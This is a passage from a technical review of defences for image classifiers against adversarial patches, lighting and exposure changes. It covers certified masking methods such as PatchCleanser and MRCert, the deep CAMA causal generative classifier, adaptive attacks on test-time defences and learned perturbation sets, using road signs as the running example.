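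Raju and Lipasti then trained the first layer to produce smooth maps by itself. They added a penalty to the loss, the total variation of each map, which sums the differences between neighbouring values:

TV = Σ |a_{i+1,j} − a_{i,j}| + |a_{i,j+1} − a_{i,j}|

Here a_{i,j} is the value in row i and column j. A row of values 1, 1, 9, 1, 1 has a total variation of 16. Spreading the spike over three cells, giving 1, 3.7, 3.7, 3.7, 1, reduces the total variation to about 5.

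In a white-box test, the attack on the unprotected network succeeded 90% of the time with the most favourable target label. The total variation penalty reduced this to 17.5%, and Tikhonov regularisation, another smoothing penalty, reduced it to 10%. Raju and Lipasti then adapted the attack to each defence. The success rate against total variation stayed at or below 20%, but the robustness of the Tikhonov version dropped by 30%, making it the weaker defence against the adapted attacks. Small changes to every pixel defeated all the versions they tried.

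Other defences without a proof of robustness did worse against attackers who knew how they worked. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) notes that such attackers defeated two early ones, Digital Watermark and Local Gradient Smoothing.

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) propose a recent defence of this kind, *STRAP-ViT*. It looks for patches inside a vision transformer, which represents each small square of the picture as a list of numbers called a token. It picks out the tokens with the most unusual statistics and alters them in randomly chosen ways. They report accuracy under four published attacks within 2 to 3% of that on clean pictures. The random choice is meant to stop attackers from adapting their patches, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

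### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, works with any classifier and comes with a proof. It tries masks all over the picture, sized and positioned so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. This avoids the usual need for software that estimates the occluder's location, which the greying method for foliage and smoke relies on.

The program first classifies the picture once under each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree, it notes the most common label and then tests each mask that gave a different one. It leaves that mask in place, adds each mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classifies the picture each time. If all these second-round labels agree, the program returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

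Imagine a picture of a stop sign that consists of six cells in a row. The patch covers one cell. Of the three masks, A covers cells 1 and 2, B covers cells 3 and 4, and C covers cells 5 and 6. Suppose the classifier labels the clean picture "stop" when any one or two of these masks are applied.

The attacker now puts a patch with any pattern on cell 3, which mask B hides. The attacked and clean pictures differ only in cell 3, so they are identical under mask B, and the classifier must give them the same label. Every combination that includes B therefore gives "stop".

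If the three labels agree in the first round, they must all be "stop", because the label under B is.

If they disagree, the most common label may be wrong. Suppose A and C give "yield" and B gives "stop". The program tests B by adding A, B and C in turn. All three combinations include B, so all give "stop", and the program returns "stop" even though two of the three original labels were wrong.

The most common label may also be right. Suppose mask A gives "yield" while masks B and C give "stop". The program tests A by adding a second mask. Adding A again leaves the label as "yield", but adding B hides the patch and gives "stop". Because the labels disagree, the program rejects "yield" and returns the most common label, "stop".

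The same reasoning covers every other case. Each test in the second round adds B at some point, which gives "stop", so a mask can pass only if all its labels are "stop". The program returns the most common label only when no mask passes. If that label were wrong, B would have given a different one and passed the test, so the most common label must be right.

This argument holds for any number of masks and any pattern in the patch. The classifier only has to recognise the clean picture with any two masks on it, and doesn't have to resist patches itself. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks with Cutout, blanking out two large squares in each training picture. To certify a test picture, the program tries every pair of masks on the clean version and checks each label against the correct one. If any pair gives a wrong label, the picture gets no certificate, although there may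 still be no patch that could fool the defence on that picture.

### Results on ImageNet

The width of the masks depends on how many the defender can afford to try. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, Xiang and colleagues set

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

where s is the step from one mask to the next, m is the mask's width, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Their ImageNet pictures were 224 pixels wide, and a patch with 2% of the pixels is 32 pixels wide. With six positions along each side, the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. There are 36 masks, each covering about 8% of the picture, and 666 different single masks and pairs to check for a certificate.

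With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on clean pictures, less than one percentage point below the same network without a defence, and 62.1% certified accuracy. The best earlier method had reached 54.6% on clean pictures and 26.0% certified. Most earlier methods used networks in which each feature depends on only a small part of the picture, which limits how many features a patch can affect but also makes the network less accurate. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to pictures with several correct labels, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for pictures with one correct label.

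PatchCleanser's main drawback was its slowness. It took an average of 0.67 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. Using the fewest masks the researchers tried cut the time to 0.08 seconds. But fewer masks must be larger to leave no gaps, so certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

### What three later methods changed

*PatchCURE* (2023) reduces the repeated computation because it can apply the double masking to a feature map partway through the network instead of to the picture, so the earlier layers run only once. Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested it in *MRCert* (2026) and found that it was 81.4% accurate on clean ImageNet pictures and certified 53.4% against a 32-pixel patch. Xiang and colleagues reported higher figures for PatchCleanser on both measures, although differences in the networks and their training may explain part of the gap.

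*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops the second round. It uses smaller masks, 48 pixels wide for a 32-pixel patch, placed so that six masks cover the patch wherever it is. If the labels disagree and one label occurs exactly six times, the program returns it. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The paper reports 84.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser. Higher certified accuracy is to be expected, because the classifier faces only one mask at a time, covering about 5% of the picture, instead of two that can cover 16%.

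CertMask is not necessarily faster than PatchCleanser, because it uses many more masks. Lyu and colleagues point out that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But by their formula, CertMask's setting for a 2% patch needs 42 positions in one direction and 28 in the other, or 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser classifies a typical clean picture about 36 times, and its masks have only 666 different combinations even in the worst case.

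Covering the patch also does not guarantee the right label. In the six-cell example, each patch position has one mask that covers it, so CertMask's rule would return a label that occurs exactly once. Suppose A gives "yield" while B and C give "stop". The rule returns "yield", which is correct if the sign is a yield sign with a patch on cell 1. But a stop sign with a patch on cell 3 can produce the same three labels, as in the second case above, so a single round cannot distinguish the two signs. The same can happen with six masks over each position, because a wrong label can also occur exactly six times. Unless the certification includes a condition that rules this out, CertMask's 75.5% is not a proved lower bound, whereas PatchCleanser's 62.1% is.

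MRCert addresses a limitation of certified accuracy, which is measured on clean test pictures with known labels. A car receives a picture that may already contain a patch, and it has no correct label to check against. Its software could test whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked picture, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the labels always disagree when an attacker has successfully patched a picture that was certifiable when clean. The unmasked picture gets the wrong label, and the mask over the patch restores the right one. PatchCleanser and PatchCURE can still return the right label for such a picture, but they can't certify it.

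MRCert uses up to four masks at once. If no pair of masks changes the label of the unmasked picture, the program treats the picture as clean and certifies it if no set of three masks changes the label either. If some pair does change the label, the program looks for one mask under which the label stays the same when any two more are added. It returns that label, and certifies it if adding any three more masks also leaves it unchanged. The extra masks are needed because the proof has to cover both the patch already in the picture and another that an attacker might add.

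Zhou and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with patches 16 pixels wide, covering about 0.5% of each picture. The unprotected classifier labelled 14.6% of them correctly, while MRCert labelled 62.4% correctly and certified 44.2%. MRCert certified 35.1% of the pictures that had fooled the unprotected classifier. PatchCURE labelled more pictures correctly, 67.6%, but certified only 12.8%, and none of those that had fooled the unprotected classifier. With 32-pixel patches, the unprotected classifier got every picture wrong. MRCert labelled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%, while PatchCURE labelled 62.2% correctly and certified none.

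The certificate guarantees only that the label is the one MRCert would return for the picture without the patch, and that label may itself be wrong. MRCert also certifies fewer clean pictures than PatchCURE. Certifying all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, compared with 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

| Method | Masks combined, at most | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy, 32-pixel patch |
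|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 2 | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | 2 | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask | 1 | 84.5% | 75.5% (as reported) |
| MRCert | 4 | 81.3% | 39.5% |

### What the proof assumes about a road sign

The certificates apply to patches up to a stated size and number, and the proof assumes that nothing outside the patch changes.

An attacker may use more than one sticker. McAfee's researchers started with four on their speed limit sign. To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser has to replace each single mask with a pair, so a certificate requires the right label under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 basic masks, that makes 66,711 combinations. Four stickers would require combinations of up to eight masks. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the pixels and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.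 Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE, a newer method, could not certify any picture against two patches 48 pixels wide.

The defender could instead treat all the stickers as one large patch, but that also lowers certified accuracy. It was 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture.

A mask that covers a square patch may not cover a long, thin strip of the same area, like the tape that fooled the Teslas. Xiang and colleagues also used masks of six shapes to certify pictures against every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels. Certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square patch of that size.

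When a 30-inch-wide stop sign fills the crop, a 32-pixel patch, or 2% of the image, corresponds to a sticker only just over 4 inches across. The black rectangle that made LISA-CNN mislabel three different signs covered about a fifth of each sign, roughly ten times that area.

The masks also remove more of the sign when it fills the crop. Two 64-pixel masks, one above the other, can hide an area about 64 pixels wide and 128 high, probably enough to cover the first digit of a speed limit. A "30" and an "80" would then look the same, so no classifier could label both masked signs correctly. At least one of the signs would get no certificate, even though a 32-pixel patch might be too small to hide the digit. Certified accuracy is therefore likely to be lower for speed limits than for stop signs, which differ from other signs in shape, colour and lettering. Xiang, Lyu, Zhou and their colleagues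 all tested their methods on general collections of photographs, not on road signs.

A change in exposure alters every pixel, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Even if one photograph of a sign is certified, a photograph of the same sign taken one stop darker needs its own check. A large, bright sticker could cause this change if the camera's automatic exposure darkens the rest of the picture in response. Most shadows and beams of light also cover too much of a sign to count as a small patch.

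These limits probably explain why PatchCleanser gave false guarantees when Sato and colleagues tested it with infrared lasers. Zhou and colleagues proved that a successfully attacked picture can pass the check with pairs of masks only if the clean picture would have failed it or the attack exceeded the stated limits. A laser spot has no sharp edge, so there may have been no single mask that covered all of its light.

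A defender can allow for some spill around a sticker, such as lens blur, by planning for a larger patch than they expect. When Xiang and colleagues assumed up to four times the patch's true area, accuracy on clean pictures barely changed, although certified accuracy gradually fell. A larger margin doesn't help with a change in exposure, which affects the whole picture, because a mask that size would leave no sign to classify.

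## Inferring what was done to the image: the deep CAMA model

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) proposed a more general approach than masking. Its classifier, the deep causal manipulation augmented model (deep CAMA), estimates what happened to the image and allows for it when choosing the label. The paper compares this to a child who has learned what an elephant is and can then recognise one in a photograph taken in any light, because the child understands that light affects how the picture looks but not what the animal is.

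The paper mentions lighting and stickers as changes that people cope with easily. Microsoft's patent application for the method, *Robustness Against Manipulations in Machine Learning* (Zhang and Li, 2020), also lists an unusual light level, an unusual exposure setting and a sticker over a road sign. But the researchers tested none of these. Their image experiments used shifted handwritten digits and small computed changes to every pixel, so the results are only indirect evidence about road signs.

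### Three causes of an image

Zhang and colleagues treat an image X, the classifier's only input, as the effect of three causes. Y is the class, such as the digit 7. M, the manipulation variable, covers whatever someone could change without changing the class, such as the digit's position or rotation. Z covers the remaining causes, such as the writer's style, which nobody can alter in the given application.

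A valid manipulation changes M but not Y, Z or the process by which the three causes produce the image, so a 7 shifted to the left keeps its shape. Erasing part of an 8 to make a 3 is not valid, because it changes Y. It is not always clear whether a manipulation is valid, as the dispute over the tape on the 35 mph sign showed.

### An illustration with two pixels

An invented example shows what a classifier gains by estimating M. Suppose every image has two pixels and M is a single factor that multiplies the brightness of both. At normal brightness, class A has the pixels (0.8, 0.4) and class B has (0.4, 0.4). The camera records (0.4, 0.2). The table shows the squared error that remains when each class is used to explain this image.

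| Brightness | Error for class A | Error for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| One factor for both pixels | 0 (factor 0.5) | 0.02 (factor 0.75) |
| A separate factor for each pixel | 0 (factors 0.5 and 0.5) | 0 (factors 1 and 0.5) |

A classifier that assumes normal brightness chooses B, but one that estimates the brightness chooses A, because A at half brightness matches the image exactly. B cannot match the image at any brightness, because multiplying two equal pixels by the same factor leaves them equal.

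If the manipulation M can apply a separate factor to each pixel, both classes can match the image exactly, so the image no longer provides evidence for one over the other. Estimating M therefore helps only if M is too limited to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

### The model and its encoder

Deep CAMA is a generative classifier, so it models how each class produces images. In symbols, its model is

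p(x, y, z, m) = p(m) p(z) p(y) p(x | y, z, m)

The first three factors give the probability of each manipulation, style and class before anyone has seen the image. The last factor comes from a neural network, the decoder, which turns a class, a style and a manipulation into a picture. In the version for digits, the style z is a list of 64 numbers and the manipulation m is a list of 32, and no one decides in advance what each number means.

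Multiplying p(m) by p(y) treats the manipulation as independent of the class. This may be false in the training data. For example, if most photographs of motorway signs show them in open daylight, brightness is a clue to the class. But deliberately changing M breaks that link, so Zhang and colleagues leave the dependence out of the model.

Classifying an image means working backwards from the picture to its causes. The encoder does this with two networks:

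q(z, m | x, y) = q(m | x) q(z | x, y, m)

The first factor estimates the manipulation from the image alone. The second estimates the style using the image, a candidate label and the manipulation. Each estimate consists of a mean and a spread, from which the program draws random values.

Deep CAMA simplifies the inference by estimating M without a label. It draws one value from the image and uses it for every class, whereas the two-pixel example fitted the brightness separately for each class and found a best factor of 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. If Deep CAMA's value were 0.5, the errors would be 0 for A and 0.04 for B, and the model would choose A. At 0.75, the errors would be 0.05 and 0.02, and it would choose B. The label changes at a factor of two-thirds, so the encoder must already have learned fairly well what dimmed images look like.

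### Training on clean images

When all the training images are clean, Zhang and colleagues set M to zero, which they write as do(m = 0). Training should then give the observed images and labels as high a probability as possible. For one image, the logarithm of this probability is

log p(x, y | do(m = 0)) = log ∫ p(x | y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) dz

The integral adds up the contributions of every possible style. With 64 numbers per style, no computer can evaluate it exactly, so the researchers maximise a quantity that is never larger, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

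ELBO = E_q[ log ( p(x | y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) / q(z | x, y, m = 0) ) ]

"Evidence" is the statistical term for the probability a model gives to the observed data. E_q means the average over styles drawn from the encoder, so the program needs only a few samples instead of every style. The ELBO can't exceed the true value because the average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average.

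Suppose there are only two styles, both equally common, and the decoder gives an image a probability of 0.08 in one style and 0.02 in the other. Leaving out the factor for the class, the evidence is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, and its natural logarithm is −3.00. If the encoder gives each style a probability of 50% for this image, the ELBO is the average of log 0.08 and log 0.02, or −3.22. The correct probability of the first style for this image is 0.04/0.05, or 80%. If the encoder gives that probability, the ELBO rises to −3.00 and equals the log evidence. Maximising the ELBO therefore trains the decoder to give the images a high probability and the encoder to find the right styles.

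In Zhang and Li's version, the parts of the network that deal with M stay fixed during this phase, so a model trained only on clean images has not yet learned what any manipulation looks like. A developer can add manipulated images to the training set, marked only as manipulated, and the encoder then estimates M for each one.

### Choosing a label

To classify an image, the program draws one value m from the encoder. It then draws K styles for each candidate label c and computes

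score of label c = log Σ_k [ p(x | y_c, z_k, m) p(y_c) p(z_k) / q(z_k | x, y_c, m) ]

This is Bayes' rule with the sum over styles estimated from samples. A label scores well if the decoder can reproduce the image from that label, a plausible style and the estimated manipulation m. Dividing by q corrects for the encoder drawing some styles more often than others. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Since every label uses the same m, the score doesn't account for how unusual that manipulation is.

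### Fine-tuning on unlabelled images

Zhang and colleagues also let the model learn about a manipulation from the test images themselves, without their labels. This is a form of test-time adaptation. Because the label is unknown, the program adds up the possibilities:

ELBO(x) = log Σ_c exp( ELBO(x, y_c) )

Fine-tuning raises this quantity on the test images and the ordinary ELBO on clean training images, but adjusts only the networks that deal with M. The networks for the class and the style stay fixed, so fine-tuning can't change what the model has learned about how a 7 looks. Zhang and Li describe a looser version that also adjusts the style encoder and the network that combines the three causes into an image.

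The formula gives the most weight to the label that already fits best. If the ELBO is −10 for label A and −12 for label B, improving the fit for A gets 88% of the weight and improving the fit for B gets 12%. This helps the model learn the manipulation if the leading label is right, but fine-tuning can strengthen the mistake if it is wrong. The method therefore probably needs a model that already labels a fair share of the manipulated images correctly.

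### Results on digits

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by shifting the digits up or sideways. An ordinary network trained on centred digits made many errors on shifted ones. Adding horizontally shifted digits to its training set made it more accurate on horizontal shifts but less accurate on vertical ones, and adding vertically shifted digits had the opposite effect. A larger network had the same problem. In a convolutional network, training on vertical shifts still reduced accuracy on horizontal ones, but training on horizontal shifts barely affected accuracy on vertical ones.

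Before fine-tuning, deep CAMA trained on clean digits was only slightly better than the ordinary network. The researchers say they do not claim that, without fine-tuning, generative models cope better with unseen manipulations. Fine-tuning on unlabelled digits with the same kind of shift clearly raised accuracy. Fine-tuning on vertical shifts did not change accuracy on horizontal ones.

For vertical shifts, fine-tuning on 1% of the manipulated test images was enough, which is about 100 images if it means 1% of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. Unless they say otherwise, the researchers fine-tuned on half of the manipulated test images in the shift experiments and on all of them in the attack experiments. In the attack experiments, the model was therefore tested on images it had already adapted to, though without their labels.

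Another experiment included shifted digits in the training set. When the decoder then redrew a shifted digit with M set to zero, the same digit appeared in the centre. This is the best evidence that M represented position separately from the digit's identity.

The comparison favoured deep CAMA in one respect, because its encoder has convolutional layers, which suit shifted images, while the ordinary network in the main experiment had none.

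### Results under attack

The researchers also attacked the classifiers with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once by a fixed amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. On digits, deep CAMA was much more accurate under both attacks than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning raised its accuracy under attack by another 20 to 40 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean digits.

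For colour photographs, the researchers used only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, because fully generative classifiers of this type are less than 50% accurate on clean pictures when all ten classes are included. With two classes, deep CAMA was 88.85% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary convolutional network. Deep CAMA was more accurate than the convolutional network under attack. Fine-tuning mostly added 5 to 8 points, but did not help under PGD with a large ε of 0.2. Deep CAMA's training set also included noisy copies of the pictures, which may account for some of its robustness.

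### What the reviewers said

*A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The meta-review concluded that the paper's merits outweighed its problems, but described the causal framing as mostly decorative. This criticism is fair for the image model. Nothing in the model influences M, so setting M to zero is the same as conditioning on M = 0, as the paper points out. Without the causal terminology, the model is a variational autoencoder (a standard encoder and decoder trained with the ELBO) with two groups of hidden variables.

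The meta-review also suggests that deep CAMA may seem robust only because it is inaccurate on clean pictures, since more accurate networks may be easier to attack. The results on MNIST digits count against this being the full explanation, but MNIST is a very easy test.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked for comparisons with other models that use hidden variables, and Zhang and colleagues added two. Both performed close to deep CAMA on vertical shifts, but at least one did much worse under PGD. The reviewer replied that those models should have been fine-tuned as well. Without fine-tuning them, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from separating M from Z and how much from adapting to the test images. Another reviewer suggested training an ordinary network on both kinds of shift, which would be a strong competitor whenever the developer can foresee the manipulations.

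### Attacks on generative classifiers

Deep CAMA builds on an earlier generative classifier that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma described in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018). They expected such classifiers to resist attacks because an attacked picture should be unlike any real picture of the wrong class. Their experiments seemed to confirm this.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then reduced that classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its score for each label combined four terms, but only the term measuring how well the hidden variables predicted the label differed much between labels. Tramèr and colleagues attacked that term alone with PGD, averaging over 100 random samples so that the attack did not depend on chance. The classifier's own random sampling also made it mislabel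 even unaltered digits 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until it was misclassified. More samples would fix this but make classification slower.

This attack would not work on deep CAMA without changes, because deep CAMA has no separate term that predicts the label from the hidden variables. But deep CAMA also relies on random samples, and the tests in its paper used only FGSM and PGD. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all 13 defences they had circumvented. One group didn't respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

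*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general reason for doubt. Such models are trained to predict every pixel, and the label is a tiny part of that task. The paper's model needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or over 10,000 bits in total. Knowing which of ten classes the picture belongs to can reduce that total by at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A model can therefore describe pictures very well and still classify them badly. Adding a separate reward for correct labels raised the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% to 83.2%.

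Fetaya and colleagues also tested whether their models could reject attacked pictures as improbable. They used an attack that starts from a real picture of another class and moves gradually towards the target picture. It never succeeded undetected on MNIST and always did on CIFAR-10. To find out why, they blended pairs of real pictures from different classes. On MNIST, the model usually assigned the blends a low probability, and every blend passed as a real picture in only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed in all the pairs, so an attacker could move from one class to another without producing a picture the model would reject.

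The researchers then replaced the black background of the MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 pictures. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it again assigned the blends at least as high a probability as real pictures. Detail unrelated to the class therefore seems to cause the failure. A road sign should be easier to model than a frog because its design is fixed, but a crop that includes trees and buildings behind the sign adds the same kind of irrelevant detail.

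Even an almost perfect generative model does not guarantee protection against attacks. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which the model is as close to the true distribution as one likes, yet an attacker can make it misclassify about half of the inputs it had classified correctly by changing them slightly, and the model cannot detect the changes. The example relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. Points in that outer shell need only move a short distance to reach a small inner region where the model is confidently wrong.

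Zhang and colleagues suggested that a better generative model of photographs would make deep CAMA more robust. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence against this. Its classifier, which belongs to the same family as diffusion image generators, was the most accurate generative classifier on CIFAR-10 at the time. But it was only slightly more robust to common image damage than ordinary networks, if at all, and adversarial changes still caused it to misclassify images. It had no manipulation variable and no fine-tuning, so these might still help.

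### Attacks on models that adapt

A fair test of a defence requires an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Deep CAMA's reported gains from fine-tuning don't come from such a test. On the aeroplanes and frogs, the researchers computed the attacked pictures without taking fine-tuning into account, then measured accuracy on them before and after fine-tuning.

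Other defences that adapt during use have done badly once attackers allow for the adaptation. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine of them. Some clean up each picture before classification, and others adjust the network. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by attacks of at most 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

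| How the defence adapts | Accuracy reported | Accuracy when re-tested | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the picture until differently processed copies get similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Alters the picture to make it look unattacked to a second network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Increases the network's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
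| Passes the network's features through a stabilising layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |

None of the nine defences was significantly better than a good network that does not adapt, and four made the network they were protecting less robust. The defences also took 2 to 518 times as long to classify a picture.

In several of the original evaluations, the developers relied on transfer attacks computed on the network without the defence. A common attack program weakened these tests further because it returns the original picture when it fails to fool a network, so many of the supposedly attacked pictures were clean. For the stabilising layer, replacing the clean pictures with the altered versions that came closest to causing an error reduced accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%. Croce and colleagues still consider adaptation promising and published recommendations for testing it.

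Deep CAMA's fine-tuning most closely resembles the defences in Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, which update the network on the unlabelled pictures it has to classify. These defences are harder to attack because the attacker has to submit the pictures before the update, and the pictures affect the updated network. Chen and colleagues therefore simulate the update. They compute pictures that fool the current network, run the update on them, and add the updated network to a list. They then look for pictures that fool every network on the list, and repeat.

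One defence, RMC, retrains the network for each test picture on the most similar training examples. Its accuracy on digits was 97.7% under a standard attack and 0.5% under the simulated-update attack. Another, DENT, adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. Its developers had reported gains of more than 20 points on CIFAR-10, but Chen and colleagues found a gain of less than 3 points over the same network without adaptation. Nobody in these studies attacked deep CAMA, but its gains of 20 to 40 points come from the same kind of test on which RMC scored 97.7%.

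Chen and colleagues did find that updating helped when they repeated adversarial training from scratch for each new batch of test pictures, using fresh random numbers the attacker could not know. This raised accuracy under the strongest attack they tried from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on MNIST. This retraining takes far more computation than adjusting part of a network, and a car could not do it while approaching a sign.

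### Which changes the model suits

A change in exposure comes close to deep CAMA's assumptions, because it affects the whole picture in much the same way whatever the sign is, and a few numbers can describe it. The two-pixel example also shows the model's main limit. If the camera overexposes both classes by two stops, every pixel is at least 1.6 times the original maximum. The sensor then records (1, 1) for both, so estimating the exposure cannot help the model tell A from B.

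Exposure also involves more than brightness, because dark pictures are often noisy or blurred too. In the published version of their study, Drenkow and colleagues found that a classifier's robustness depends heavily on how factors such as light and camera settings influence one another in the environment where it operates. M would have to represent the combinations that cameras produce, and the developer would need training or fine-tuning images that contain them.

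A camera does know its own settings, however, and deep CAMA has a version that could use them. Zhang and colleagues designed it for tables of measurements, in which some causes of X are known. If C stands for those causes, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) = p(y) p(x | y, c) / Σ_y′ p(y′) p(x | y′, c)

A change in C then does no harm as long as the model has learned correctly how C affects X. In an artificial data set with 500 test cases, shifting C greatly reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network but had little effect on that of deep CAMA. Deep CAMA's accuracy fell when it was given a wrong causal diagram. Nobody has reported testing this version with shutter speed, aperture and ISO as the known causes, although SNAP's photographs would be suitable for such a test.

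The alternative, rejecting unfamiliar pictures, can be too cautious. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, URejectron, on German road signs, and it rejected all the harmlessly altered ones, such as slightly brighter signs. A model that recognised the extra brightness as a value of M could label these signs instead.

Ordinary shadows and branches also fall on signs regardless of the sign's class, but M has to represent their position and shape as well as their darkness. CompositionalNets handle branches by estimating only where they are. Deep CAMA's decoder has to reproduce every pixel, including the branch's, so a branch that resembles part of another sign may count as evidence for that sign.

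Optimised stickers fit the model's assumptions worst, because the attacker chooses the pattern to suit both the sign and the classifier, which makes M depend on Y and on the model itself. Zhang and colleagues state that their method is for manipulations that do not depend on the class, and that its design excludes attacks computed from the target model's gradients. The largest gains in the paper are nevertheless against FGSM and PGD, which are such attacks. A sticker can also contain more detail than M can hold. The 7 by 7 pixel colour rectangles that Wu and colleagues used for training have 147 values, while M has 32 numbers for digits and 64 for the aeroplanes and frogs. Enlarging M would let the model describe more stickers, but it could also let a wrong class fit the image, as with a separate brightness factor for each pixel.

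A moving car may also struggle to collect suitable pictures for fine-tuning. A camera that records 30 frames per second takes 100 pictures in just over three seconds, about as many as the digit experiment needed. But those digits belonged to ten classes and shared one manipulation, which helps the model separate the class from the manipulation. A hundred frames of a single sign share both the sign and the light, so the model can't tell from them which features come from the sign and which from the light. The car would have to collect pictures of several signs in similar light, and the light may change before it has enough. Zhang and colleagues leave manipulations that change over time to future work.

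## Learning how images vary, then training on it or adapting to it

Deep CAMA uses its variable M while it classifies an image. A developer can instead use such a variable during training to generate changed versions of each image, and train an ordinary classifier to give every version the same label. The trained classifier does not estimate how an image was changed. Other methods keep the original training and adjust the network to the images it receives in use.

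### Learning the possible changes from pairs of photographs

Adversarial training needs a set of permitted image changes, but no formula covers every way light can fall on a scene. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned the set from pairs of images, such as two photographs of one scene under different lighting.

Their model, a conditional variational autoencoder, has three parts. The encoder receives both images and summarises the difference between them as a list of numbers z. The decoder g receives only the first image x and the list z, and has to reproduce the second image x̃. A third network, the prior, predicts from x alone which values of z are likely. Training maximises

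E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x) )

The first term rewards an accurate reproduction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's values of z stray from those the prior expects. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from packing a whole copy of the second image into z. The learned set for an image x is then

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

which contains every image that the decoder can produce from x with a z of size ε or less, measured relative to the prior. Wong and Kolter prove that a model that does well enough on the training objective can closely reproduce the real changes and gives them a high probability. The classifier's training then searches for the z that causes the highest loss, much as Wu and colleagues searched for the worst rectangle.

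For lighting, the researchers used photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each under 25 different lights. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic, so these results don't cover whole-image classification or road signs. The table gives the share of pixels labelled correctly. Half of the lighting changes in the validation photographs had a z of 7.35 or less, and all had a z of 17 or less.

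| Training images | Test photographs | Worst change, ε = 7.35 | Worst change, ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lighting angle | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| Photographs under all the lights | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Random outputs of the decoder | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Worst outputs of the decoder | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

Classifiers trained on real photographs handled ordinary lighting changes best, while those trained on the decoder's worst outputs did best in the worst-case tests. Those tests used the same decoder as the training, which favours the second approach. At ε = 17, the decoder also begins to add dark shadows that obscure objects, so some of the errors may be unavoidable.

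The method did better on classification. Wong and Kolter trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of severe blur, weather and digital damage. A network trained directly on the damaged pictures reached 87.7% accuracy on such damage, and one trained on the decoder's worst outputs reached 90.3%. On three kinds of damage that neither network had seen, accuracy was 85.0% and 89.9%, respectively. Under the worst change with ε = 10.2, it was 17.8% and 55.6%.

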